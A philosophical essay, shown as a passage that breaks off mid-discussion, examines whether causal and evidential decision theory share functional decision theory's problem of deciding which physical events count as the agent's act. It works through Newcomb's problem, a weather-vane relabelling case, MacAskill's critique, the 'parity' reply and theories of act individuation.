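# Do causal and evidential decision theory share functional decision theory's problem of identifying the agent's act?

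## Three decision theories and the objection from implementation

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what will happen. The usual answer is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. She then takes the option with the highest total. Most decision theorists accept this rule, but they disagree about how to calculate the probabilities. Each one is the probability of an outcome *supposing she takes the option*, and there is more than one way to interpret that supposition.

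Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) have been around for decades. An agent who follows CDT ranks options by what they would cause, holding fixed whatever they cannot affect. An agent who follows EDT ranks them by how good an outcome she should expect, given that she takes them. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They hold that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and choose as if she were fixing that output wherever anything computes the function, which might include a duplicate's head or a predictor's computer.

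Critics object that no fact determines which physical processes compute a given function. If they are right, FDT gives its followers no definite advice. Defenders reply that CDT and EDT also have to say which physical event is the agent's act. To judge this reply, we need to state the objection exactly, and it contains two complaints that need separate treatment.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma

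The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied her and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The predictor has now left, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

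The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always get $1 million, while two-boxers nearly always get $1,000. The case for two-boxing is that the million is already there or already absent, and either way both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Schwarz's lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* add a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whether the friend saw a million or nothing, she would advise taking both boxes. The agent knows this in advance, so it is hard to see why she should wait for the advice before taking both.

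Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus since Robert Nozick first discussed the puzzle in print. Neal also points out that the predictor can be far from perfect. It only has to be accurate enough for CDT and EDT to disagree. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, conditional on the agent's choice, once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

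In the other standard case, which has no predictor, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The two know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations, and neither can influence the other. The agent's payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation corresponding to the opaque box being full. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing in 1979 that the two problems share a structure.

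### One formula and the term that changes

All three theories fit a single formula. Write *a* for an option, *s* for a state of the world (such as "the opaque box is full"), *u*(a, s) for the value to the agent of taking *a* in state *s*, and P for her credences, meaning her degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Then the expected utility of *a* is

EU(a) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s, supposing a) × u(a, s).

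Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write out the three theories in this way, and only the probability term differs from one to the next. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the same observation about the older pair: both maximise expected utility and they part ways over how to define the expectation. The three versions of the term are these:

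- EDT uses P(s | a), the agent's credence in *s* conditional on her taking *a*.
- CDT uses P(s | do(act = a)), her credence in *s* after an imagined intervention that sets her physical act to *a*.
- FDT uses P(s | do(F(x) = a)), her credence in *s* after an imagined intervention that sets to *a* the output of her decision function F on her present input x.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting a variable to a chosen value, recomputing everything downstream of it, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Other versions of CDT do not use Pearl's diagrams, but the differences do not matter yet.

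In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing gives the EDT agent strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so she values it at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty, so she values it at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore one-boxes. The CDT agent has some credence p that the box is full, which stays the same whichever act she supposes. She values one-boxing at p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she two-boxes. The FDT agent supposes that her function has a different output, and the prediction changes with it, so she gets the same values as the EDT agent and one-boxes. In the twin dilemma, the CDT agent defects and the other two cooperate.

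FDT and EDT agree on both cases but disagree on a third, the smoking lesion problem. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, fatal lung cancer. An agent who follows standard EDT refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The FDT agent does so because the lesion is only correlated with smoking and, unlike a predictor, does not compute what she will do.

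An FDT agent, then, can never work out what to hold fixed from correlation alone. Schwarz describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the partner is merely similar to the agent, and the agent is 80% confident that they will choose alike. Each gets five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, the confessor gets no prison time and the other gets eight years. This is enough for an EDT agent to calculate that staying silent has an expected value of −2.4 and confessing −4, so she stays silent. An FDT agent also has to know whether the partner computes the same function as she does, computes something suitably close to it, or merely resembles her in ways that make their choices match.

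Levinstein and Soares accept this consequence. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Then a blue-eyed FDT agent also takes both boxes, since nothing about eye colour depends on her function. But in another of their cases, Death consults an appointment book that reliably lists where the agent will be. They count the book's entry as depending on her function, although the book runs no copy of her reasoning. Unlike CDT and EDT, FDT therefore needs to distinguish things that depend on the agent's function from things that are only correlated with it.

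### How the functional supposition works

An FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem proceeds roughly as follows.

1. She builds a model of her situation. It has variables for physical facts, such as what her body does and whether the opaque box is full. It also has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, including her own decision function on the input she now has. Arrows between the variables record what would change with what.
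2. She sets the output of her own function to "one-box".
3. She follows the arrows outward and recomputes whatever they reach. Her body takes one box. The prediction becomes "one box", subject to the predictor's 1% rate of error, and the credence that the box is full becomes 0.99.
4. She leaves alone every variable that no arrow connects to her function's output.
5. She works out the expected utility of the resulting scenario, discards it, starts again with "two-box", and compares.

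At the third step in the twin dilemma, when the agent imagines that the function outputs "defect", she imagines both herself and her twin defecting, because she takes both of them to be running it. Any process that counts as the agent, or as running her decision function, is an *instance*. FDT has her suppose that all the instances change together.

Yudkowsky and Soares say there is *subjunctive dependence* between two processes when their results would vary together because they compute the same function. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be confident that the other shows the same, though neither calculator affects the other and their designs may differ. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because one would still be pink if the buyer of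 the other had picked green. Yudkowsky and Soares count ordinary causal dependence as a special case, since a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

The proposal has two acknowledged problems, which are easily confused. The first is that the agent may have to suppose something impossible. F's output on input x is a mathematical fact, so if she is going to one-box, supposing that F outputs "two-box" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. A conditional with an impossible "if" part is a *counterpossible*, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to reason with counterpossibles. They call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

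The other gap is in how the model's arrows are drawn. The procedure above starts from a finished model, so someone must first decide which physical things in it depend on the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working that out from observation and experiment as "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Levinstein and Soares say that a full statement of the theory needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, but they leave that to future work because they think it is clear what depends on what in the cases they discuss. That is a reasonable way to show what FDT would recommend once the arrows are in place, but it doesn't answer the objection from implementation, which questions whether there are facts for the arrows to record. Even a perfect theory of counterpossibles, which could explain what would follow if F(x) were different, would leave open whether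 a given brain, computer or cloud computes F.

### Implementation, labelling and Putnam's rock

A calculator is a physical object that computes abstract functions. *Implementation* is the relation between a physical process and the abstract computation it carries out. The simplest account of it has two parts, a labelling and a test of fit. The *labelling* assigns computational states, inputs or outputs to physical states, so that a certain voltage is a 1 or a certain pattern of lit segments is the number 7. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) states the core idea of the test: causal relations among the physical states must mirror the formal relations among the states of the computation.

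Even in a purpose-built device, the function computed depends on how we label the voltages. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes an electrical gate with two inputs. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. If we count anything over 5 volts as a 1 and everything else as a 0, the gate computes AND, giving a 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we instead count anything over 2.5 volts as a 1, the same gate computes OR, giving a 1 when at least one input is 1. Both labellings fit everything the gate does or would do.

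Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that the freedom to label goes much further. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose one alternates between two states, A and B, and we want to show that a rock implements it between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. Each of the seven minutes therefore has its own set of physical conditions, which we can number 1 to 7. We can define state *a* as being in any condition from set 1, 3, 5 or 7, and state *b* as being in any condition from set 2, 4 or 6. If we label *a* as A and *b* as B, the rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A over the seven minutes, as the automaton does. The same method works for any other object and automaton, so Putnam concluded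 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton.

*Liberal implementation* is the view that any labelling that fits a process makes it an implementation. It implies that almost everything computes almost everything, and few people accept it. Chalmers objects that Putnam's labels fit only the run that took place. They don't cover what the rock would have done had the sun come out at 12:03, or states of the automaton that did not occur that morning. Stricter accounts of implementation require a process to match the automaton in these cases too. Putnam's result is also limited to automata without input or output. He conceded that it does not extend unchanged to other automata, because we can't call just anything an input. A decision function takes beliefs and evidence as input and gives a choice as output, so Putnam's result does not directly show that rocks compute what a particular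 agent should do in Newcomb's problem.

Still, the worry has a modern form. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss a theorem, proved by Sutter and colleagues the same year, about neural networks, which are computer models made of layers of simple connected units. Suppose a network performs a task correctly, is large enough, and meets a mild condition on how its layers relate. If labellings can be arbitrarily complicated, the network implements every algorithm for that task, even by a standard that tests what would happen if someone intervened on its parts.

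But the theorem takes the network's inputs and outputs as given and leaves the labelling unconstrained only for what happens between them. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence by the function, not the method of calculating it, so calculators of different designs can count as a pair. FDT is therefore less exposed to this result than the phrase "the same algorithm" would suggest, and its weak point is how inputs and outputs are labelled.

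### MacAskill's two charges

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) raises several problems for FDT, the last of which is that it is "deeply indeterminate". This claim is stronger than saying that an agent may be uncertain. Someone who is uncertain whether a predictor is running her function can assign a credence to it and calculate accordingly, but if the matter is indeterminate, there is no fact for the credence to be about. MacAskill's claim contains two charges.

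The first can be called the interpretation charge. Suppose a foreign calculator is identical to an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one doesn't and omits it wherever the ordinary one does. Asked for 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator displays 5 and the foreign one displays –5. Perhaps the foreign machine computes the sum and then negates it, in which case the two run different algorithms. Or perhaps people in its country of origin use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, in which case the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there is no deeper fact behind these readings, only two physical processes and a choice about how to read them. A predictor's simulation of an agent is also a physical process, so whether the predictor ran *her* algorithm, and therefore whether she should one-box or two-box, also depends on how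 one reads the symbols.

The example supports less than MacAskill concludes from it. Suppose, counterpossibly, that 2 + 3 were 6. The foreign machine would then display –6, whether it computes sums in a strange notation or negated sums in the familiar one. The displays are therefore linked in the same way on both readings. An FDT agent would get different advice under the two readings only if she let exact copies of her function vary but held fixed every other function whose value follows from it. But Yudkowsky and Soares let everything that subjunctively depends on the function's output vary, including even a predictor's imperfect mental model of the agent. MacAskill partly anticipates this reply, and says that the same problem would affect any account of when one process depends on another that runs a different algorithm. It is fair to ask for such an account, but to show the problem he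 needs a case in which the choice of labels creates the link between two things, and the calculators are linked whichever labels we choose.

The second, which might be called the excess charge, starts from the best reply open to Yudkowsky and Soares, which is to adopt a worked-out theory of physical computation. MacAskill answers that nearly all such theories rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, that many mappings are usually available, and that very many processes therefore run very many algorithms at once. Suppose the process underlying some part of the US economy has the same structure as the agent's decision algorithm. When she supposes that the algorithm gives a different output, she must then suppose a different economy as well as a different prediction. In Newcomb's problem the FDT agent prefers one box by $979,000, the gap between $990,000 and $11,000. If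 the imagined change in the economy favored taking both boxes and was worth more than that to her, she ought under FDT to take both, even though the economy has no bearing on the boxes.

These charges are independent, and answering one can make the other worse. Suppose FDT's defenders adopt liberal implementation, on which nearly everything computes nearly everything. There is then a definite fact about what computes what, which answers the charge that nothing settles the matter. But the excess charge becomes as serious as it could be, because the theory now implies that an economy isomorphic to the agent's computation exists, and MacAskill no longer has to imagine one arising by coincidence. Conversely, an account could be so demanding that only brains and computers satisfied it, yet still leave open how to interpret their outputs, as with Shagrir's gate. Excess would then be a minor problem,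 but the interpretation charge would stand.

MacAskill raises a related objection that can be mistaken for the implementation objection. He argues that a continuous series of cases runs from a brute statistical regularity to a genuine predictor, and that somewhere along it a tiny physical change must switch FDT from two-boxing to one-boxing. His objection is about where the boundary falls, so there could still be clear cases on either side. The implementation objection, if it succeeds, takes away the clear cases too.

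In June 2026 the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay quotes both of MacAskill's examples at length as part of a broader argument that FDT has no real content and, as it stands, "isn't a theory. It's a collection of suggestions." Bentham's Bulldog argues that defenders cannot say two systems run the same algorithm whenever their outputs always match, because FDT is meant to treat matching outputs differently from a shared computation. The blogger adds that there seems to be no privileged measure of how similar two algorithms are, once we set aside the correlation between their outputs and irrelevant similarities, such as whether the two agents make similar jokes.

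When the essay discusses impossible suppositions, it concludes that FDT gives no answer in Newcomb's problem "as long as the predictor isn't running an exact simulation" of the agent. That argument leaves the case of an exact simulation untouched. Only the further argument, about whether there is a fact that two systems run the same algorithm, threatens FDT there. The essay's sweeping conclusion therefore depends heavily on this point of MacAskill's, and the essay adds little to his defence of it.

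Bentham's Bulldog also poses a puzzle. Someone has been psychologically identical to you at every moment up to a prisoner's dilemma that the two of you now play, and that person defects. You don't know what they did, and the question is what you have most reason to do in light of all the facts. It seems that you should defect too. But if you defect, the two of you have run the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. If you cooperate, you have run different algorithms, so you should defect. This circle arises only if what you do next helps determine which function you were running. A worked-out account of implementation would presumably settle that beforehand, from how you are disposed to respond to a given input. The puzzle is therefore better read as a result of lacking such an account than as a new difficulty.

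### The weather vane

The following invented case has what the calculators lack. An agent is choosing between tea, which is worth 5 to her, and coffee, which is worth 8. A distant weather vane is equally likely to point north or south, and she receives a further 100 if it points north. Nothing she does affects the vane, and neither drink is evidence about which way it points. Coffee is clearly the better choice.

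We now stipulate that the vane counts as computing her decision function, with one direction standing for the output "tea" and the other for "coffee". We have to stipulate this because Putnam's argument assigns the labels only after the fact. If the vane points north, a labeller who wants a match will call north "tea" or "coffee" depending on which the agent ends up drinking. Labels assigned in this way cannot help her choose. For FDT to give a recommendation, the labels must be fixed before she chooses. They must also cover the direction in which the vane does not point, so that there is an answer to how the vane would point if her function had its other output.

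If we grant all that, the FDT agent calculates as before. She supposes that her function outputs "tea" and that her hand and the vane change to match, and she calculates the expected utility. Then she does the same for "coffee".

| Label on north | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What the FDT agent drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 5 + 100 = 105 | 8 + 0 = 8 | Tea |
| "coffee" | 5 + 0 = 5 | 8 + 100 = 108 | Coffee |

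Once the vane is an instance, supposing an output settles which way it points, just as supposing "cooperate" settles what the twin does, so her even credence about the vane no longer affects the calculation. If north is read as "tea", she gives up the better drink to secure a payment she cannot influence. If north is read as "coffee", she chooses the better drink, but she would sacrifice up to 103 to avoid switching to tea, even though the coffee is only 3 better.

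Stipulating that the vane is an instance at all illustrates the excess charge, and the difference between the rows illustrates the interpretation charge. The interpretation charge is serious here, unlike in the calculator case, where the two calculators' outputs stay correlated however anyone reads them. Only the label connects the agent and the vane, so reversing it reverses FDT's advice while every physical fact about the vane, the wind and the agent stays the same. If CDT and EDT share FDT's problem, it should be possible to change their advice in a comparable way.

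## The reply that every decision theory has the same problem

Reversing a label on a weather vane reversed what an FDT agent should drink. Defenders of FDT can answer this without finding the right label. They point out that a CDT or EDT agent also relies on links between her options and physical events, and that physics doesn't supply those links either. They conclude that a critic who gives up FDT for this reason has no better theory to adopt. This is a *tu quoque* ("you too") argument, which we can call the *parity reply*.

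Its defenders have mostly made it in passing, in comment threads and asides. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To rank her options, an agent must tie each one to some physical event or events.
2. She also needs a relation that settles what else to suppose different when she supposes that she takes a given option.
3. Physics alone fixes neither the events nor the relation.
4. So if the lack of such facts leaves FDT's advice indeterminate, it leaves the advice of CDT and EDT indeterminate too.
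5. A defect that every candidate has is no reason to prefer one candidate to another, so the indeterminacy can't count against FDT alone.

The opening premise is hard to deny. "One-boxing" has to correspond to something that happens in the room with the boxes, and saying which event or events count as the agent's taking an option is *act identification*. A CDT agent's option is already a physical action, so she only has to say which one. But an FDT agent starts from an abstract output of her decision function, and she has to identify which events count as that output, first in her own body and then wherever else it occurs.

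The relation in premise 2 is causal dependence for CDT, the agent's conditional credence for EDT, and subjunctive dependence for FDT.

A complete physical description of the room would give the position of every particle and the laws of nature, but it wouldn't label anything "one-boxing". If the laws are deterministic, they also allow only one future from that arrangement of particles, in which the agent does what she in fact does. To work out what would happen if she acted differently, someone has to change the description, and the laws don't determine where. Changing a nerve signal just before she acts would leave the prediction unchanged, but changing the state of the world a week earlier might alter it.

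The weak point is the move from premise 3 to step 4. Physics alone doesn't fix who owns a house, but deeds and property laws help settle it, so there is a fact about who owns it. Similarly, an EDT agent's credences settle what varies with her options, and she has those credences whether or not anyone could read them off a list of particles. For the conclusion to follow, premise 3 would have to be that *nothing* a CDT or EDT agent may properly use fixes these things. That much stronger claim needs a separate argument for each theory.

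### Who has made the reply

MacAskill complained that, without an account of subjunctive dependence, FDT is less a decision theory than "a promissory note". Abram Demski, who works on the foundations of decision theory, replied in the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the problems behind the "deep indeterminacy" affect other theories as well, and that FDT is an attempt to address them directly. In particular, Demski argues, CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given without explaining how an agent could learn it, so in this respect it is as much a promissory note as FDT. Demski credits the point to Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.

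Demski expects people to think that causal structure is easier to learn than the structure FDT requires, and offers an example to challenge this. A robot repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Demski suggests that the robot would find it easier to infer that it directly controls the copy than to work out that the two are running on different computers, and perhaps it would. The example counts against the view that causal structure is obvious. But a CDT agent would call the robot's inference a mistake, and an engineer could prove it by interfering with one computer and showing that the other is unaffected. So the robot doesn't know a fact about causal structure, whereas MacAskill objected that FDT has no corresponding fact to know.

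Against EDT, Demski mentions agents who are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. For example, if such an agent proves she will one-box, her credence that she will two-box is 0. P(s | a) is usually defined as P(s and a) divided by P(a), so it is undefined when a is two-boxing, and she has no value to assign to that act. This is a real gap in EDT, but it arises because she knows too much about what she will do and has nothing to do with labels.

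When Bentham's Bulldog revived MacAskill's argument in 2026, some readers repeated the parity reply, this time about Pearl's interventions. One of them granted that nobody knows how to construct the diagrams of logical dependence that FDT requires, but said that almost the same is true of causal diagrams. This reader argued that Pearl's definitions are close to circular. An experimenter may know how to carry out an intervention, but a natural definition of one is that it changes one variable and affects others only through that variable, and "affects" is already a causal word. That may be so, but being unable to define causation in non-causal terms doesn't make it arbitrary what causes what.

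Schwarz describes a more concrete difficulty with interventions. Suppose an agent's general disposition to follow CDT or EDT can cause her to one-box, but random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles can too. The fluctuations break the correlation between the act and the disposition, as an intervention in the technical sense is supposed to do. Evaluating do(one-box) then amounts to supposing that a fluctuation moved her arm. She has no control over the fluctuations, and they don't respond to her beliefs or desires, so Schwarz concludes that this would be the wrong way to judge whether one-boxing is worth choosing. A causal theorist who uses Pearl's tools therefore needs an account of which interventions represent a choice. The example suggests how to give one, because it contains a reason to reject the muscle fluctuation, whereas nothing in the weather-vane case favoured one label over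 the other.

Defenders of FDT sometimes conflate this argument with a related one, that CDT agents also have to reason about impossible suppositions. Demski once argued for this from the idea that physics is mathematics, but has since withdrawn the argument. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published the report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Schwarz as denying that Lewis's, Joyce's and Skyrms's versions of CDT involve anything impossible when they evaluate ordinary options. Schwarz adds that Pearl's version plausibly doesn't either. On Lewis's account, an agent considers the closest possible world in which she acts otherwise. One of the 2026 readers, unimpressed by Schwarz's denial, asked whether there is any fact about which world is closest. That changes the subject from whether a supposition is possible to whether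 anything settles what would be so if it were true, which is the question that matters for the parity reply.

The broadest version of the reply comes from another commenter on MacAskill's essay, who suspects that we can't reason abstractly about anything without picking out algorithms in physical processes, but admits to not knowing how to justify this. If this were true, all of science would share FDT's problem, and a critic could hardly object to FDT for relying on something that everyone relies on. But FDT might still rely on it more than other theories do. For example, a biologist who describes a cell as copying information doesn't usually have to decide whether a weather vane is copying it too.

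Demski also concedes that "greater indeterminacy is still worse", and that already having many ways to go wrong is no reason to welcome more. Defenders of the reply tend to leave this out. The concession qualifies a suggestion about Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with credences and revise them on evidence. Bayesians already regard the probabilities in a decision problem as deeply indeterminate, because nothing in the world dictates their starting credences. Demski suggests that they may therefore be less troubled if FDT's suppositions are indeterminate too, and may treat those as subjective as well. So even the reply's main author treats the amount of indeterminacy as relevant, which step 5 does not take into account.

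### What "the same problem" could mean

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "CDT and EDT have the same problem" has at least three readings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The reply could mean that followers of all three theories must answer the *same question*, namely which events are the act and what varies with them. This is true, or close to it, so a critic can't reject FDT merely for needing an answer or for lacking a finished one. CDT itself is a family of theories that spell out causal dependence differently, and Demski says that "FDT" was also meant as an umbrella term, with some of its vagueness intended. But two unfinished theories are equally good on this point only if both are equally likely to be finished. MacAskill allows that "very major work" might produce a version of FDT that overcomes the problem, but doubts that the work would be worth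 doing.

On a stronger reading, the question lacks an answer in the same way for each theory. FDT's critics say that whether something computes the agent's function depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. A defender of FDT would have to show that what causes what, or what an agent should expect given her act, also depends on an arbitrary choice. If it did, the implementation objection would no longer support CDT or EDT over FDT, at least in the cases where the match held. Showing that causal structure is hard to discover would not be enough. If two quantities rise and fall together, a diagram with an arrow from the first to the second may fit the observations exactly as well as one with the arrow reversed. But the two diagrams imply different results if somebody intervenes, so an experiment could resolve the observer's uncertainty.

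The claim could also be about *extent*. Perhaps the three theories leave their verdicts unsettled equally often, and with as much at stake, whatever the reasons. Extent matters most to someone who wants advice. If CDT left agents without a ranking as often as FDT does, FDT agents would gain nothing by switching to CDT, even if CDT's gaps came from vagueness about closeness between possible worlds and FDT's from freedom of labelling.

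Two theories can have the same kind of problem to very different degrees. Suppose there is no fact about whether an agent's act begins with a signal in her brain or with the movement of her arm. CDT would then contain some indeterminacy of the relevant kind. But in most decisions both candidates have nearly the same consequences, so CDT gives the agent the same ranking with either. If FDT's labels changed its ranking in most decisions, its indeterminacy would matter much more than CDT's.

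Demski's remarks about causal structure support the claim that the theories face the same question. The question about Lewis's closest world gives at least some initial support to the stronger claim that they lack an answer in the same way. No one who has made the reply has tried to compare how serious the problem is for each theory, and Demski's concession, the only relevant remark, leaves open the possibility that it is worse for FDT.

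### What a shared defect excuses

In ethics, philosophers call this pattern of argument *companions in guilt*. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that objective moral values would be so strange, and so hard to know about, that we should not believe in them. He thought his opponents' best reply was to look for companions in guilt. He found an example in the eighteenth-century philosopher Richard Price, who had argued that the senses can't account for our ideas of number, identity or causation either.

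Mackie thought an empiricist could give a respectable account of most of the items on Price's list, which would mean they never had the problem. He thought any that resisted such an account should be rejected along with objective moral values. Defending a view by saying that others share its problem can therefore fail either because the others don't have the problem or because they should be rejected too.

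Terence Cuneo avoided the second outcome in *The Normative Web* (2007) by choosing a companion that is very hard to give up. He argued that facts about what we have reason to believe share the features that people object to in moral facts. We can't sensibly deny that there are such facts about belief, so the features can't be disqualifying. The argument's two premises are that moral facts and their companion are alike in the relevant respect and that the companion is in good standing.

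The parity reply as stated above has only the premise that the three theories are alike in having this problem. A defender of FDT can use that premise against a critic who prefers CDT, but it doesn't show that FDT gives anyone advice. An agent facing Newcomb's problem still doesn't know what to do after learning that CDT gives her no answer either. If all three theories failed, we should conclude that we need a fourth, or that there is less to say about rational choice than decision theorists had hoped.

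A defender of FDT could supply the missing premise. Nearly everyone agrees that CDT recommends taking both boxes, even though causal theorists still argue about how to define causal dependence. So a theory can leave such questions open and still give some advice, and the same should hold for FDT. This is a good argument, and it answers the simplest form of the promissory-note complaint. It doesn't help with the weather vane, where the problem was that two completed labellings gave opposite results.

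Another exchange under MacAskill's essay shows that the details of the likeness matter. MacAskill objects that a tiny physical change must at some point switch FDT's advice, and Demski replies that tiny changes can switch anyone's choice. If one action is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a slight adjustment can reverse their order. Another commenter imagines a traveller choosing between two hotels while the price of the more expensive one gradually falls. At some price she abruptly switches hotels, and nobody thinks this is a flaw in her reasoning.

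The comparison is fair as far as the switch itself goes. But when the traveller changes hotels, the two are almost equally good for her, so very little hangs on where the switch comes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent who knows that the predictor just fails to count as an instance favours two boxes by $1,000. If she knows that it just qualifies, she favours one box by $979,000. The hotels are companions in abruptness but not in the size of the jump. Demski has a better companion in CDT, where a small physical change might also alter what causes what, and a defender of FDT would do well to rest the reply on that. (An agent who is unsure which side of the line she is on can shift her credence gradually, and then her valuations change gradually too.)

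If another theory shares FDT's problem in only some decisions, that excuses FDT only in those decisions. Suppose that in a hundred varied decisions, the choice of labels left CDT's ranking open in five and FDT's in sixty, including those five. A critic who prefers CDT could not fairly hold the five against FDT, but could still count the other fifty-five. All sixty would count for someone who only wants to know whether FDT can guide a choice.

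### A test by relabelling

To find out how much the theories share, from here on we apply the same test to each. We change the labelling, keep the physics and the agent's evidence fixed, and see whether the ranking of her options changes. The physics includes what each thing would do in other circumstances, as well as what it does. The agent's evidence includes her credences about physical events, described without the disputed labels.

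The test is fair only if it meets two conditions. First, it must compare rankings of the things the agent can physically do, not of their names. If we swap the words "one-box" and "two-box", a CDT agent will say she is one-boxing but will still take both boxes. Second, a follower of the theory must have no principled reason to reject either labelling. If the theory of implementation that FDT's defenders hope for excluded the weather vane, a reversal in that case would no longer count against them.

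In the weather-vane case, tea is worth 5 and coffee 8, with a further 100 if the vane points north. A CDT agent keeps her credence that it points north at one half, because nothing she does affects the vane. An EDT agent uses the same credence, because neither drink is evidence about the wind. Both agents therefore add 50 to the value of each drink.

| Theory | North labelled "tea" | North labelled "coffee" |
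|---|---|---|
| CDT | Tea 55, coffee 58 | Tea 55, coffee 58 |
| EDT | Tea 55, coffee 58 | Tea 55, coffee 58 |
| FDT | Tea 105, coffee 8 | Tea 5, coffee 108 |

Only an FDT agent has any use for a label on the vane, so a fair comparison must also test the labels that followers of CDT and EDT use. When the agent picks up her coffee, a signal leaves her brain, her arm moves, and a cup rises from the counter. A causal theorist has to say which of these events is the act that the agent supposes to be different, and an evidential theorist has to say which one she conditions on. The stronger form of the parity reply succeeds only if two defensible answers lead to different rankings of the tea and the coffee.

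## Which event is the act

When an agent lifts a cup of coffee, a signal from her brain moves her arm, and her arm raises the cup. It usually doesn't matter which of these events we call her act, because each causes the next and she gets her coffee either way. To tell whether the choice ever changes a ranking, we need to know what decision theorists take an option to be, but they haven't agreed and few have worked on the question. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, remarks that expected utility theory is easy to apply at a roulette table, where the rules of the game specify the options, and that philosophers have hardly asked what the options are anywhere else.

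### Functions and propositions

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage treated an option as a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes someone who finds a berry and isn't sure whether it is a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan. Her option of eating it assigns a pleasant outcome to the states where it is a blueberry and a nasty one to the states where it is a tutsan. The function doesn't specify which kind of berry it is, and it shouldn't, since she doesn't know.

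Savage's options, though, are functions, which don't happen at a time or place. Someone still has to say which function corresponds to which hand movement, and Schwarz considers that step far from trivial. Savage's agent must also rank every such function. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that these include acts she thinks impossible, such as making a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip, and that she has no credences about what she will do.

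In 1965 Richard Jeffrey proposed treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. An option is then a proposition that the agent can make true if she pleases, such as "I eat a berry from this shrub". EDT needs acts to be something like propositions, because an EDT agent has credences conditional on her acts, so acts must be the kind of thing she can have credences about. David Lewis, a causal theorist, took the options to be the most detailed propositions that an agent can make true "at will", but Schwarz complains that Lewis didn't explain that phrase.

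Some true descriptions of her options lead to terrible advice. Suppose a blueberry is worth 5 to her, a tutsan berry −50 and eating nothing 0, and she is 90% sure that the berry is a tutsan. If we describe her option as "I eat a blueberry", its expected utility is 5 in both EDT and CDT, because supposing that she eats a blueberry rules out the poisoning. If we describe it as "I eat this berry", its expected utility is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 50 = −44.5. Even if the berry really is a blueberry and both descriptions are true, only the second reflects her doubts. To identify her act, we therefore have to choose a description as well as an event.

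### One act or two

Philosophers of action have argued about whether different descriptions of what a person does refer to one act or several. In a 1963 essay, Donald Davidson described someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Davidson held that this person does one thing, which we can describe in four ways. In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman held that there are several acts, because an act is a person's having a certain property at a certain time, and flipping a switch is a different property from alerting a burglar.

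Goldman argued partly from causes and effects. Applied to this case, his argument is that if flipping the switch and alerting the burglar were the same event, they would have the same effects. But flipping the switch caused the light to come on, and it would be odd to say that alerting the burglar did. A follower of Davidson can answer that this only sounds odd, because it describes the cause in a way that doesn't help explain the effect. Similarly, "the event reported on page 5 caused the fire" may be true but unhelpful.

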